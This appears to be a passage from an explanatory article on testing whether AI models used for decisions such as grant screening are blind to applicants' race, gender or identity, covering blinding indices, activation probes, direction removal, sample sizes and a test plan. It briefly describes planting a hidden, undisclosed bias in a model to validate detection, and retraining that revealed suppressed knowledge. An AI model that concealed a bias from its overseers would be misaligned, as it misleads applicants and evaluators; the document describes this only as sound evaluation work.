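Researchers disagree about whether 0.30 is acceptable. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, treats anything up to 0.30 as successful blinding. A study of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, classifies a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above. With only 100 answers, the margin of error is about 0.17, so the true value could be above or below either limit.

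Bang's index can also mislead when both groups prefer the same answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients in the real group and 36 of 45 in the sham group believed they had received real acupuncture. Both groups were about equally optimistic, but the index is 0.50 for the first and −0.60 for the second, which could be misread as showing that the first group had discovered the truth and the second had been deceived.

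Petroff and colleagues instead compare the share of each group that gives a particular answer. Here the difference is 75% − 80%, or −5 points, close to the 0 that perfect blinding would give. They also advise against offering "don't know", because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. At two sites of one trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. A designer can require a model to guess.

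A trial at the US National Institutes of Health shows why the choice of measure matters. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes how new reviewers scored 1,200 real grant applications, 400 from Black researchers and 800 from white ones, with and without identifying details. With the details removed, reviewers guessed the applicant's race correctly in 67.5% of reviews. Always guessing "white" would have been correct in 66.8%, so by this measure the blinding looks almost perfect.

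But reviewers of redacted applications guessed "Black" for 28% of the Black applicants and only 2% of the white ones. That 26-point gap shows that the text still revealed something about race, though less than the full applications, where the gap was 56 points. In about 22% of reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the applicant or research group. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* explains that reviewers can recognise researchers because they work on narrow topics, include recognisable preliminary data and often cite themselves.

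### Choosing the baseline

Even a perfectly redacted file may allow better guesses than a coin toss. A funder can't hide the research topic from a reviewer, and some fields have many more men than women. The relevant measure of leakage is therefore

accuracy from everything the model sees − accuracy from the permitted information alone

The San Francisco researchers used this kind of baseline when they compared guesses from redacted police reports with guesses from the alleged offences. A designer who used chance as the baseline would count information the model was meant to have as a failure of the redaction. But if the permitted information is a strong proxy for what was redacted, the designer should reconsider whether to permit it.

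A guesser may fail where a more capable model would succeed. If the guesser succeeds, the clues were available, but the model making the decision may not have used them.

### Looking inside the model

A designer with access to the weights can look for the fact in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. A probe is a small predictor trained to recover the fact from these numbers. If the probe beats the baseline on new cases, the activations contain information about the fact. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal method for measuring what activations reveal beyond a chosen baseline.

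A probe can detect an inference that the model never states, but it can also give a false positive. If the activations encode an applicant's hobbies, a powerful probe may predict gender from them even though the model did not infer it. A simple probe, on the other hand, may miss a fact that the model represents in a complicated way.

Removing the information and checking whether decisions change is a more direct test of use. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about one group, did the same for another group, and took the difference as a direction u. They then shifted each activation v along that direction to a point b midway between the groups:

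v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The activations no longer distinguish the groups along this direction. Removing such directions in four open models reduced racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 points, and typically below 1. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, yet removing them also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to race as well as to any difference in prestige.

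The edit can also damage the model. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so a changed decision might reflect lost ability. A designer can check for this by making an equally large edit in a random direction, which should have much less effect on the gap between groups. If the original edit doesn't change the decision, the model may still hold the fact elsewhere in its activations.

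### Retraining tests

If a developer claims that a model's weights lack some knowledge, the natural test is to train the model further and see how quickly the knowledge returns. The developer needs a comparison model that never learned the subject, because any model improves when taught it.

To distinguish remembering from learning, a developer can divide the missing facts into two unrelated halves, train both the supposedly ignorant model and a comparison model on one half, and test them on the other. If the supposedly ignorant model improves more on the second half, its weights probably still contained those facts. Training on text from a different subject is an even clearer test, and it quickly exposed knowledge that circuit breaking had only suppressed. These tests cover only the training methods the developer tries, and an attacker may find a better one.

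### How many cases a test needs

If a guesser chooses between two equally common groups, the 95% margin of error after 200 guesses is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

A guesser who gets 51% right may therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 58%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 guesses. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small, so a designer who wants to claim ignorance should decide beforehand how much leakage is acceptable and require the whole range to fall within that limit.

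In the trial by Nakamura and colleagues, redaction appeared to halve white applicants' advantage, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, by making their scores worse. The main test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not significant, but it may have missed a real difference. It had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the apparent effect was half that size.

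If 10% of decisions change in a swap test, the test needs about 870 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 3 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 1 point takes nine times as many. Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs for each condition, which was enough to reveal the large effect of dates but too few to rule out a small effect of gender. Running the same case many times does not replace a varied sample. For example, Howell and colleagues collected a very large set of responses, but it covered only ten papers.

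A designer can check the test itself by planting a bias in the model and seeing whether the test finds it. If the test misses the planted bias, it is poor evidence that a real one is absent. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not to mention it, and their method detected 85% of these biases.

### A test plan for screening grant applications

In September 2026, a network of academics used AI to reject half the cybersecurity research proposals in a call funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reports that the network agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash. UKRI itself plans to start with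 a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

Such a trial is also a good way to test blinding. Suppose a funder has 2,000 past applications and wants a model to screen them without knowing the applicants' names, genders or universities. The funder lets the model see the research field, grant type and scientific proposal. Before testing, it decides that gender may shift decisions by at most 2 percentage points, and that the redacted text may improve guesses of gender by at most 5 points over the permitted information.

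The test should average several scores for each application. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six open models on 2,267 British applications and found single scores inaccurate. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between reviewers.

The funder could then run these tests:

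| Test | Applications | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search prompts for planted names, universities and pronouns | 300 | Any planted item gets through |
| Swap names and universities in the originals | 2,000 | None; this shows how much the model needs blinding |
| Swap remaining clues to gender in the redacted versions | 2,000 | The shift could exceed 2 points |
| Guess gender from the redacted versions | 2,000 | The gain over the baseline could exceed 5 points |
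| Remove the gender direction from the activations | 2,000 | The gap between men's and women's pass rates could have changed by more than 2 points |

If the search misses none of the 300 planted items, its true miss rate for items of that kind is probably below 1%. The funder should also check that redaction has not removed any of the science. Automation matters because staff in the American trial needed 2 to 8 hours to redact each application and another 2 to 4 hours to check it.

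The swaps should use the real instructions and the real cut-off for rejection. For example, in the redacted versions, the funder could change "mentoring women in engineering" to "mentoring students in engineering". If 10% of decisions change, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the measured shift must be below about 0.6 points for the model to pass.

For the guessing test, the funder trains one predictor on the research field and grant type and another on the whole redacted application, then tests both on applications they were not trained on. Suppose the first is right 66% of the time and the second 70%. The estimated leakage is 4 points, whereas comparing the second predictor with chance would give 20. If one predictor is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the applications, the margin of error is about 2 points. The true leakage could be 6 points, so the redaction fails and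 the funder has to find out which clues the second predictor used.

The removal test requires an open model, such as the Gemma model that did best in Yusuf's study. A retraining test would serve no purpose, because the funder does not claim that the model's weights lack information about researchers. But a model may recognise a project from published work, so the funder should ask a separate copy to name each applicant. It should then check whether the applications that the copy recognises receive unusually high scores.

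The funder also has to measure how much accuracy the model loses when names are hidden. It can check whether the model's scores agree less with reviewers' scores without the names, although reviewers who saw the names may share the bias. A better test would use the later results of funded projects, but the funder has no such results for the applications it rejected.

Passing these tests would support the limited claim that names did not reach the model and that gender probably shifted its decisions by less than 2 points through the clues tested. The claim would apply only to that model, those instructions and similar applications. The funder should repeat the tests when any of these changes, and keep applicants' identities in a separate file to compare outcomes between groups after each round.
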